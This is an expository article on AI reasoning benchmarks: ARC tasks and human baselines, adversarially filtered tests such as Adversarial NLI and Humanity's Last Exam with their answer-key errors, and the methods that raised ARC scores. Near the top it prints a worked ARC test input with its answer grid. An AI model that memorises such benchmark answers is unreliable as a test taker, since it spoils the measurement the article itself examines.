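0 4 0        0 4 0   0 0 0   0 4 0

             0 0 0   0 0 0   0 0 0
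             0 0 0   0 0 0   0 0 0
             0 0 0   0 0 0   0 0 0

             0 0 0   4 0 4   0 0 0
             0 0 0   0 0 0   0 0 0
             0 0 0   0 4 0   0 0 0
```

Every input is 3×3 and every output 9×9, so each output divides into nine blocks the size of the input. Each block is either empty or a copy of the input. Here the copies are at the top left, top right and bottom centre, where the input has its 4s. The rule is therefore to replace each coloured cell with a copy of the input and each black cell with an empty block. The other pairs have different colours and arrangements, so the rule cannot depend on the digit 4 or on these three positions.

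The test input has six coloured cells, which means six copies:

```
Test input   Answer
7 0 7        7 0 7   0 0 0   7 0 7
7 0 7        7 0 7   0 0 0   7 0 7
7 7 0        7 7 0   0 0 0   7 7 0

             7 0 7   0 0 0   7 0 7
             7 0 7   0 0 0   7 0 7
             7 7 0   0 0 0   7 7 0

             7 0 7   7 0 7   0 0 0
             7 0 7   7 0 7   0 0 0
             7 7 0   7 7 0   0 0 0
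```

Guessing is hopeless, because even a solver who knew the size of the output would face 10⁸¹ possible grids. The task also shows how much program length depends on the language. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, the rule fits on one line because NumPy includes the Kronecker product, a matrix operation that carries out nearly all of the rule. Without it, a programmer would need several nested loops. A developer who has studied this task might add the Kronecker product to a solver's toolkit, and the solver would then not have to discover the idea itself.

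### How well people do

The claim that ARC is easy for people was at first based on tests of very few people. Chollet's original check involved three. *ARC Prize 2025* mentions two testers who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and together solved them all. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) found in *Fast and flexible* that participants solved 80% of their tasks on average, but the study used only 40 tasks, all from the easier training set.

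In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested people on all 800 public tasks. They recruited 1,729 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each $10 plus a possible $1 bonus. After a tutorial and a quiz, most participants received five random tasks from either the training or the evaluation set, with three attempts at each. On average, 10 to 12 people completed each task. Only the first test input counted, which made the few tasks with several test inputs a little easier than under the original rule.

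| Attempts allowed | Training tasks solved | Public evaluation tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% (57.6–61.5%) | 47.8% (41.6–54.6%) |
| 2 | 72.6% (69.7–73.7%) | 60.2% (52.4–65.4%) |
| 3 | 76.2% (73.3–77.2%) | 64.2% (55.9–68.9%) |

The ranges allow for missing data, since about a quarter of the participants in the evaluation group did not finish. Their remaining tasks are all counted as failed in the low figure and as solved in the high figure. Vahdati and colleagues cite the study for an average of 77% on the evaluation tasks, but the study reports 64.2%.

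For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one participant found the solution. The average scores were much lower because a task counts as solved here even if most people who tried it failed. If each of ten people has a 30% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A program that solves 64% of the evaluation tasks in three attempts matches the average participant, but it would need nearly 99% to match the group. When the study came out, the better of the two programs LeGris and colleagues used for comparison solved 42% in two attempts, while people solved 60.2%.

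LeGris and colleagues warn that their averages describe internet workers paid at a particular rate and are not a universal measure of human ability. Higher rewards for correct answers might have changed the result.

Estimates of how long people need also vary. *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 30 seconds for a first-generation task. LeGris and colleagues measured an average of 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the training tasks and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation tasks. Participants spent much of that time drawing the grid and describing the solution in words. For correct solutions, LeGris and colleagues estimated the thinking time alone at 66 seconds on the training tasks and 97 seconds on the evaluation tasks.

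### Whether everyone shares the priors

A fair comparison requires every test-taker to start with the same basic notions, and the human results are only indirect evidence that they do. In the evaluation group, 16.7% of participants solved none of the tasks they tried, though some may have lost interest or struggled with the drawing tools. All participants were adults who did paid work online, so they were used to screens and probably to grids and diagrams. LeGris and colleagues give no breakdown by country or culture. To find out whether the notions are universal, researchers would have to test young children or adults with little schooling.

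Some tasks also seem to require more than the four groups of priors. LeGris and colleagues found that people tend to struggle with tasks that require laying one part of a grid over another and combining the two by a logical rule. A rule such as "colour the cell if exactly one of the two parts has colour there" is routine for a programmer but hard to derive from ideas about objects, counting or simple geometry. Chollet acknowledges, as a weakness of ARC, that researchers may not understand core knowledge well and that the tasks may not capture it well.

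### How new and how varied the tasks are

Hand-made tasks have an advantage over generated ones, because a developer who obtained or imitated a generator could produce unlimited practice material and again raise a system's skill through more training data. But making a task by hand does not guarantee that it is new. Chollet concedes that he could not quantify how difficult it is to generalise from the training tasks to the evaluation tasks, and that many of the 1,000 tasks may overlap in their concepts. Vahdati and colleagues report that most tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning and that the types of transformation show statistical regularities. A set of operations written for the public tasks should therefore also work on some of the hidden ones. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

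*ARC-AGI-3* later used a practical test of novelty that resembles Chollet's theory. It treated two environments as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. It also concludes that private tasks should come from a different distribution than the public ones. The 2019 collection has one format and one set of priors, so a hidden task may be new in its details but familiar in type.

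The same goes for the designer's taste. Chollet does not say who drew each task, but all of them follow his idea of a good puzzle. If he was fond of symmetry, it is probably too common in both the hidden and public tasks, and a solver that is good at symmetry would appear more general than it is. Keeping tasks secret does not correct this bias. It would help to know whether success on ARC goes with success at other kinds of unfamiliar problems, but Chollet acknowledges that he had not established this.

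Tasks written by other people can partly check whether a solver has adapted to Chollet's taste in puzzles. ConceptARC, the collection that Beger and colleagues used to compare models with people, has different authors, so a solver that did well on ARC but badly on ConceptARC might have adapted in this way. But ConceptARC is organised around the same core knowledge priors, so a solver that did well on both could still depend on Chollet's choice of priors.

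## Test questions chosen because models fail them, 2018–2026

Chollet chose the first ARC tasks by his own judgement. Researchers who test language models have often used adversarial selection instead, keeping only questions that current models get wrong, so that nobody has to predict what will be hard for models. A program can select the questions, or people can write questions until a model gets one wrong.

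### Filtering by machine

In 2018, Rowan Zellers and colleagues published SWAG, a test of common sense with about 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives the start of a scene from a video caption and four possible endings, one real and three written by a language model. Machine-written endings tend to have a recognisable style, so a system might spot the real one without understanding the scene. Zellers and colleagues therefore used a procedure they called adversarial filtering:

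1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each question.
2. A classifier learns, from part of the questions, to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. On the other questions, the program replaces the wrong endings that the classifier spots easily with ones it finds more convincing.
4. The program divides the questions differently and repeats the last two steps until the classifier does little better than chance.

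People scored 88% on the finished test and the best model less than 60%. Within months BERT, a new language model from Google, scored 86%. The wrong endings had been selected using weaker models, and BERT could identify them. In 2019 Zellers and colleagues built a successor, HellaSwag, using BERT as the filter and a better model to write the endings. People scored over 95% and the best model less than 48%, but by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 nearly matched people on that test too. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) cites evidence that filtered tests can saturate faster than ordinary ones.

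### One round of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, put people in the place of the program. Their test is about natural language inference (NLI). A system reads a passage and a statement, and decides whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. An example from the second of the three rounds shows how the method works:

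1. The researchers train several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on older NLI collections and on the data from round one. A randomly chosen copy answers each time, so that writers can't exploit the quirks of a single model.
2. A paid online worker receives a passage and a target label. This passage describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, and the label is "definitely incorrect".
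3. The worker writes "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." If the model gives the target label, the worker tries again, up to ten times. Here the model takes the statement to be correct, so the worker has fooled it, and explains why it probably failed.
4. Two other people check the label, and a third breaks a tie. For this statement one checker chose "definitely incorrect" and another "neither", and the third agreed with the writer. The researchers discard a statement if the checkers and the writer still disagree.
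5. Only confirmed failures go into the test set. Statements that the model got right become training data for the next model, along with many of the failures.

Some workers wrote only for the test set, so that a model could not benefit from learning their style in training. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 49.7% on these workers' statements and 53.7% on the whole test set.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
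|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, with more training data |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Training statements | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test statements | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts per passage, on average | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Statements on which model and writer disagreed | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Statements confirmed as model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
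| Test score of the model to fool | 0.0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Test score of RoBERTa trained on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

The models became harder to fool. Errors rose slightly in round three because of the new kinds of passage, but on Wikipedia passages alone, confirmed errors fell to 6.9%. BERT scored zero in round one because the test contained only statements it had failed. In the later rounds, one copy of RoBERTa could correctly answer items that another had failed, but the scores were still well below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues infer that the writers had found weaknesses common to this type of model.

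They proposed to continue the rounds indefinitely, so that the test would get harder as the models got better. In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues set up Dynabench, an open website for this purpose. Visitors wrote examples for a live model and learned immediately whether the model got them wrong. Dynabench started with four tasks: language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection.

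### A test tilted against one model

The scores reported by Nie and colleagues depend heavily on which model the question writers had to fool. After the same training on two older collections, RoBERTa scored 90.8% on one of them and BERT scored 86.7%. But on round three, written to fool RoBERTa, BERT led by 28.8% to 22.1%, and chance would explain a gap of only about 3.5 points on a test of that size. On round one, written to fool BERT, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT scored zero. When the models were trained on all the rounds, RoBERTa led by five points on the older collection but by only one on round three, so part of the effect remained.

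Jason Phang and colleagues examined the problem more widely in 2021, filtering existing tests with each of 18 models in turn. Stronger models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the models depended heavily on which one had done the filtering. A developer therefore has an advantage if its model was not used as a filter. Filtering with several models spreads the disadvantage more evenly, though a model built quite differently from all of them would still benefit.

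In the same year, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected that such a test leaves out much of what current models already do well. If these models handle simple negation well, for example, selecting questions they fail removes most questions about negation. A later model that had lost this ability would lose hardly any marks. The test would still show whether new models had overcome the weaknesses of old ones, but its score would be a poor estimate of how well a model understands language in general.

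### Whether more rounds help

Shirali and colleagues ask how far repeated rounds could improve models under ideal conditions. They assume that writers find every kind of error the current model makes, in proportion to how often each occurs. They also assume that a perfect classifier exists, that data is unlimited, and that developers can always find a model whose error rate on the mixture of cases they receive is within ε of the best possible. Each new mixture gives equal weight to the original cases and to the errors found in each earlier round. The final classifier takes a vote of all the models' predictions.

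Suppose ε is 1% and the original cases are representative. The first model fails on at most 1% of cases. These failures make up half of the next mixture. The second model has an error rate of at most 1% on that mixture, so it fails on at most 2% of the first model's failures. The two models fail together on at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02% of all cases. By the same reasoning, the third model rarely fails together with either of the others. A majority of three is wrong only when at least two fail, which happens on at most 0.11% of cases. In general, the error after three rounds is of order ε², compared with ε for a single round.

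Further rounds bring no such guarantee. The errors from each earlier round become a smaller part of the mixture, so a new model can repeat them and still meet its 1% target. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any choice of weights, the vote's error is at least ε²/8 in some cases. Running the three-round process three times and combining the results reduces the error to order ε³, but this takes nine rounds of writing.

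The negative result is stronger because it holds even under generous assumptions about writers and developers. But it describes an unfavourable sequence of models, and a real series of rounds might go better. To see how often the problem occurs, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times with the CIFAR-10 images and 50 times with SNLI, an older collection of NLI questions. They kept only items that a base model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible in principle. The error still levelled off above zero. However, the models were small, and the program reweighted existing items, whereas real writers would invent new ones.

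The longest experiment with real writers had more favourable results. Eric Wallace and colleagues (2022) collected adversarial NLI statements over 20 rounds, using a small set of passages, and collected non-adversarial statements for comparison. Models trained on the adversarial statements made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on the others. The adversarial statements were also more varied and contained fewer accidental clues. These results are compatible with the theorem, because the experiment compared two ways to collect training data and the theorem concerns the point at which progress may end. Twenty rounds on a few passages also can't show whether the gain would persist across a whole language. Nor do the results answer the objection about rankings, since a good training set isn't necessarily a fair test.

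### How selection collects wrong answers

Shirali and colleagues also dropped the assumption that a perfect classifier exists and gave a small share of the cases random labels. No model can learn these labels, so the cases recur as errors round after round. If their share exceeds ε, they soon make up a substantial part of the mixture.

The same thing happens in a single round if some questions have a wrong answer in the key. Let m be the share of candidate questions with a wrong key and f the share of sound questions that the models fail. If the models fail every question with a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the questions that survive is

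m / (m + (1 − m)f).

Suppose that 3% of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer key and that models fail 10% of the sound ones. The models fail all 30 faulty questions and 97 of the 970 sound ones, so 127 questions remain, and 30 of them, about 24%, have a wrong key. This share rises as models improve. It would be 6% if they failed half of the sound questions, but 76% if they failed only 1%.

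Selecting questions that models fail multiplies the odds of a wrong answer key by 1/f, which is ten in the main example. Checkers would have to catch nine out of ten wrong keys, on unusually difficult questions, just to get back to the original error rate of 3%.

Adversarial NLI shows a similar pattern. Between round one and the later rounds, confirmed model errors fell from 18.3% of all statements to about 8%, while apparent errors that the checkers did not confirm fell only from 11.4% to about 9%. The unconfirmed share of apparent errors therefore rose from 38% to 51%. Without the checkers, about half of the later test items would have been doubtful, though not necessarily wrong, since people can reasonably disagree about what a passage implies. Phang and colleagues likewise found that their filter favoured questions on which human labellers disagreed.

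### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released in January 2025. It has 2,500 public questions from over a hundred subjects, and the organisers keep a further set private to check for overfitting. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). They first had to test each question on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models could not solve it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions, and the organisers and selected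 reviewers approved the final set.

The first scores are hard to interpret because questions that models answered too well had already been removed. Roughly four out of five attempts to submit a question failed for this reason. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call these low scores "partially by design". The scores were above zero mainly because models answer inconsistently, so a model may correctly answer a question it failed during selection. Phan and colleagues warn against reading progress into small changes near zero.

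Contributors also had an incentive to write questions that the models would fail. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. A question with a wrong answer in the key passes the filter as easily as an excellent question, and its author may not know about the error.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 text-only questions in these subjects and used both FutureHouse's own agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.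 FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on a question and did not have to check the answer fully.

The audit may itself contain errors, because a published paper that contradicts an answer can be mistaken, and FutureHouse has an interest in showing what its agent can find. But the organisers' own figures are close to FutureHouse's. After further checks, Scale AI revised the paper in September 2025 to report that experts disagreed with the official answer on 18% of questions in a health-focused subset. The figure was 25% under a counting method closer to FutureHouse's.

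The formula suggests that contributors need not have been very careless to produce the error rate the audit found. If about 13,000 of 70,000 candidates (18.6%) pass a filter and 18% of those have a wrong key, as few as 3.3% of all the candidates could have had one. If 29% of the survivors have a wrong key, the original rate could have been as low as 5.4%. The calculation is rough because the 70,000 attempts include repeated tries at the same question, reviewers later removed most of the survivors, and chemistry and biology may have more errors than other subjects.

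Errors in the answer key also limit the score a system can earn by knowing the subject. If 18% of the answers in a subject are wrong, a system that knows the subject perfectly gets about 82%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had learned the key, which anyone can download, or that it made the same mistakes as the question writers. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score about 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with either error rate, at least for chemistry and biology.

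Scores have risen quickly. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In the results that the Center for AI Safety had published by late January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first with 38.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 29.9%, as reported in a South Korean newspaper article, *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (전, 2026). On 12 February the best score was 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science. Stronger models have come out since, so the record is probably higher now. Newer models can answer questions that older ones could not, but part of the rise would be expected on any test whose questions were chosen because one generation of models failed them.

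### Checking after selection

Later versions of the exam are attempts to repair it. FutureHouse vetted and released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrects faulty items in the wider exam and keeps a separate list of disputed ones. It also measures how far the flaws distort reported accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The flaws particularly affect calibration, because a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had moved the original exam to its list of legacy tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE-Diamond instead, a set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge.

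An answer key is easier to check if ordinary people can solve the questions. ARC-AGI-2, for example, could include only tasks that at least two people had solved. Expert questions are hard to verify even without an adversarial filter, and FrontierMath, a largely secret mathematics test, also turned out to have many errors.

Google DeepMind took this approach to language models in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) present 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose questions that are easy to explain and solve, and that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions. To find more failures, Google DeepMind opened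 a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

Wrong answer keys can also distort results on easy questions. If one key in 1,000 is wrong and models fail 1% of the correctly keyed questions, about 9% of the apparent failures will come from wrong keys. But almost anyone can check the key to an easy question, for example by counting the mugs in a picture.

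## How the first ARC tasks were solved, 2020–2024

Any rule that solves an ARC task must turn every demonstration input into the matching output. A computer can therefore try one rule after another and discard those that fail, without knowing the answer to the test, and the first successful programs did little more than this.

### Searching through hand-written operations

The first ARC competition ran on Kaggle for three months in 2020 and drew 913 teams. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) reports that the winning program solved 21% of the 100 private tasks, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 20%. The program's author had written 142 operations on grids. One splits a grid into objects (groups of connected cells of one colour), another picks out the object with the most coloured cells, and others rotate or reflect a grid. The program searched for a sequence of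 these operations that reproduced the demonstration outputs, then applied it to the test input.

Two steps might be enough to solve the puzzle with the coloured bars: splitting the grid into objects and keeping the one with the most cells. The intended rule compares the bars' heights rather than their areas, but both rules select the same bar because every bar is one cell wide. A search that only checks the demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish between them.

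Trying all the longer sequences quickly takes too much computation. If any operation can follow any other, 142 operations give about 20,000 sequences of two steps and about 400 million of four, so the search needs rules of thumb about what to try first. The runner-up, which solved 19% of the tasks, had 50 operations and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising candidates. Both programs did better by also working on altered copies of the demonstrations, for example with the colours swapped.

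Together the two programs solved about 31%, which was still the record in April 2023. Lab42 held two more competitions, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes, but searching through hand-written operations remained the dominant method.

Such programs show little intelligence by Chollet's definition, because their programmers did most of the learning. The 2020 winner had similar doubts: "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

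The teams' combined results in 2020 were more worrying for the test. *ARC Prize 2024*, the technical report on a later competition, states that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team. The teams had used variants of brute-force search, so about half of the tasks could be solved by a method that the test was supposed to resist.

Pooling is a generous measure, though, because it counts a task as solved if any of the 913 teams solved it. No single program came near 49%. When people's results are pooled the same way, they solve nearly all of the public tasks. The result still means a program could in principle score almost 50% on the private set by search alone.

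### Programs written by a language model

Language models did badly when they had to write the answer grid directly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. But Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached 43% on the semi-private tasks by having GPT-4o write programs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the method "generate-test-revise" in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. In outline, it works like this:

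1. A prompt shows GPT-4o the demonstrations and asks for a Python program that carries out the rule.
2. GPT-4o writes many different programs, about 2,048 per task according to ARC Prize.
3. A computer runs the programs on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the outputs.
4. GPT-4o revises promising programs that failed, and a program that passes supplies the answer to the test.

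The model can be unreliable as long as it is occasionally right. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a correct program, 100 attempts find one about 10% of the time and 2,048 attempts about 87% of the time. Checking each program against the demonstrations takes little compute and removes most of the bad attempts, although a program can fit all the demonstrations and still fail on the test input.

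This is also a search, but the language model replaces the list of 142 operations. It can use anything that Python can express, and it was trained on enough code to try plausible programs first. ARC Prize notes that when programs can be checked reliably, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power was used.

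Greenblatt's method needed OpenAI's servers and took longer than the 12 hours the main competition allowed. Mitchell asks how much brute-force computation a method can use before it violates the spirit of the challenge, which was meant to encourage methods that lead to progress in AI more generally. The main prize's limits on computing power partly answer her question, but a time limit does not restrict how a program uses the hours it is given.

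### Training on the test task's own examples

Mike Knoop and Chollet launched the ARC Prize competition in 2024, with over $1 million in prizes. The organisers reserved $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of the private tasks. Of 1,430 teams, the winner reached 53.5% with a language model and test-time training, which means updating the model's weights on the examples in a test task before answering it. A typical procedure for a task with three demonstration pairs goes as follows:

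1. The program hides the output of one pair and treats it as a question, with the other two pairs as demonstrations. Doing this for each pair gives three practice tasks.
2. It makes altered copies of the practice tasks by rotating or reflecting all the grids and swapping colours.
3. It trains the model briefly on these copies.
4. The model answers several altered versions of the real test. The program reverses the alterations and submits the most common answers.

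A program can make about 2.9 million versions of each practice task, because a grid has eight orientations and, if black stays fixed, the other nine colours can change places in 362,880 ways. The task keeps a consistent rule as long as the program alters every grid in the same way. For example, if objects fall to the bottom in the original, they move to one side in every grid after a quarter turn.

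The final vote helps because mistakes tend to differ from one version to the next, while the right answer recurs. *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a paper on the method used by the team MindsAI, reports that voting increased accuracy on the private set 2.6-fold and test-time training a further threefold. If the two factors multiply, the model solved nearly eight times as many tasks as it did with only prior training on ARC. *ARC Prize 2024* lists MindsAI at 55.5%, two points above the winner, but the team could not win a prize because it did not publish its program. With only 100 tasks, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

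Test-time training fits Chollet's definition better than the search used in 2020 does, because the system learns from each new task. But the developers still supply a lot of knowledge by deciding which alterations leave a rule intact and by training the model on many ARC-like tasks before the competition starts.

Nobody won the $600,000 prize, although by the end of 2024 a large pool of programs from the competition could together solve 81% of the private tasks.

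### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. ARC Prize had tested a preview version at two levels of computing power, with 6 and 1,024 samples per task.

| Tasks | Samples | Score | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
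| 400 public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
| 400 public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

The costs are rough because ARC Prize recalculated them using the price of a later model, $80 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The $167 figure seems to be an error, because 111 million tokens for 400 tasks would cost about $22 per task at that price. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. On the semi-private tasks, both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the higher score came from more samples rather than longer ones. Using about 170 times as much computing raised the score by 12 points.

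The run with six samples stayed within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and took first place there. It could not win the main prize, which required an open program that ran within the competition's limits.

ARC Prize called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and a qualitative change from earlier language models. It said those models mostly retrieved and applied stored routines, whereas o3 could recombine its stored knowledge into a new procedure. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, with another model evaluating which were promising. It also said that more computing power could not have produced such results with GPT-4. Greenblatt's method had already raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% through repeated attempts, so computing power clearly accounts for some of the progress on ARC. It is hard to say how much of o3's lead came from a new kind of reasoning,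 because OpenAI did not publish the necessary details.

ARC Prize did not consider o3 to be artificial general intelligence. Even with 1,024 samples, the model failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find easy. ARC Prize expected it to score perhaps less than 30% on the next version of the test, on which a smart person could score over 95% without training.

The preview's training is another reason for caution. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set. This broke no rule, because Chollet had intended those tasks for training, but it makes the comparison with GPT-4o less fair if GPT-4o was not also trained on them. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped.

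The extent of the training is unclear too. A later post, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), refers to training on 75% of the "ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include the public evaluation tasks, in which case the two public scores would be contaminated. The semi-private scores are better evidence. With six samples, the preview scored seven points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public evaluation tasks, but a gap that size could be due to chance in a test of 100 tasks.

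The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored much lower. On the semi-private tasks, it got 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. At high effort it answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the easier tasks tended to finish first.

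OpenAI confirmed that the o3 released in April was a different model from the one tested in December, with less computing power and adaptations for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained the released version directly on ARC tasks, though its training data probably included some from the web. Any of these differences could have lowered the score from 76% to 53%, so the drop does not isolate the effect of training on ARC. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* draws the more limited lesson that results from unreleased models deserve caution. Outsiders could not repeat the December test because they had no access to the model used.

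### Testing a concept in several ways

Sceptics also questioned what a correct grid proves, since a solver can produce one by accident with the wrong rule. Before o3 existed, Moskvichev and colleagues had designed ConceptARC to make such accidents less likely. It has ten hand-made tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "copy". Each task has three test inputs, for a total of 480.

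The tasks for each concept differ widely. In one task about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps lines that point the same way. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half otherwise. A routine that works by accident on one task is unlikely to work on the others.

Moskvichev and colleagues tested 415 people, the two best programs from 2020 and GPT-4, with three attempts for each test input. These are some of the results, with the average over all 16 concepts:

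| Concept | People | 2020 winner | 2020 runner-up | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 47% | 7% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| Top and bottom in 3D | 93% | 50% | 3% | 20% |
| Average of all 16 | 91% | 51% | 28% | 19% |

People did about equally well at extending a line and copying an object, but the 2020 winner succeeded far more often at extending a line. One would expect this unevenness from a program whose fixed list of operations suits some concepts better than others. ConceptARC's easier tasks also separated the two programs more clearly, by 23 points compared with two on the competition's private tasks.

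The human average somewhat overstates how well people do, because Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their 482 participants for failing very simple tasks or giving empty or nonsensical explanations. This makes sense for a study of what attentive people can do, but the programs had no comparable filter. The researchers also found a few tasks with more than one reasonable answer, and a few that a solver could get right by copying the input.

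People often made near misses, such as copying an object to the right place but deleting the original. The programs' mistakes were harder to interpret. Performance also depended on the format. Mitchell (2023) reports in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4V, which accepts images, did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version of GPT-4.

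### Asking models for the rule

Once reasoning models could match people on ConceptARC, accuracy alone no longer distinguished the models from people. Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to explain their grids. With the grids as text and a medium level of reasoning effort, o3 got 77% of the grids right in one attempt, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. Claude would have scored about 73% if the researchers had accepted grids in the wrong format.

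The researchers sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the demonstrations. One researcher classified each rule and a second reviewed the decision. In a separate check, four people independently classified 192 rules, and each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average.

About 27% of correct grids from both o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Many of the unintended rules were for tasks about overlapping shapes. In one, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle around the shape. This rule worked for the demonstrations and would have worked for all three test inputs, so extra test inputs would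 not have exposed it.

Beger and colleagues found that the models' stated rules matched their grids in over 90% of cases. This makes the rules informative, but they may not show how a model found its answer, since it could have produced the grid in some other way and then written a rule to fit it. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 test inputs three times each, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe a model's general tendency rather than a fixed method for each task.

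### Whether another route counts

A correct answer reached by an unintended rule is arguably still correct, because the demonstrations never state the intended rule and a solver that finds another rule consistent with all of them has done what the task asked. ARC's scoring only compares grids, so it accepts a correct grid whichever rule produced it. Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules incorrect, and they accept that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be useful, for example for finding patterns in protein sequences. They also concede that people might use similar shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours, which nobody had tested.

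The reply works well for a single puzzle, but a benchmark score is supposed to predict how a system will do on other problems. Beger and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of this. When o3 worked with text and could run Python code, it stated the intended rule for 275 test inputs and got the grid right for 264 of them, or 96%. For another 137, it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations, and got 76 right, or 55%. The unintended rules therefore often failed on the next grid, although some of the difference in accuracy may arise because harder tasks invite such rules.

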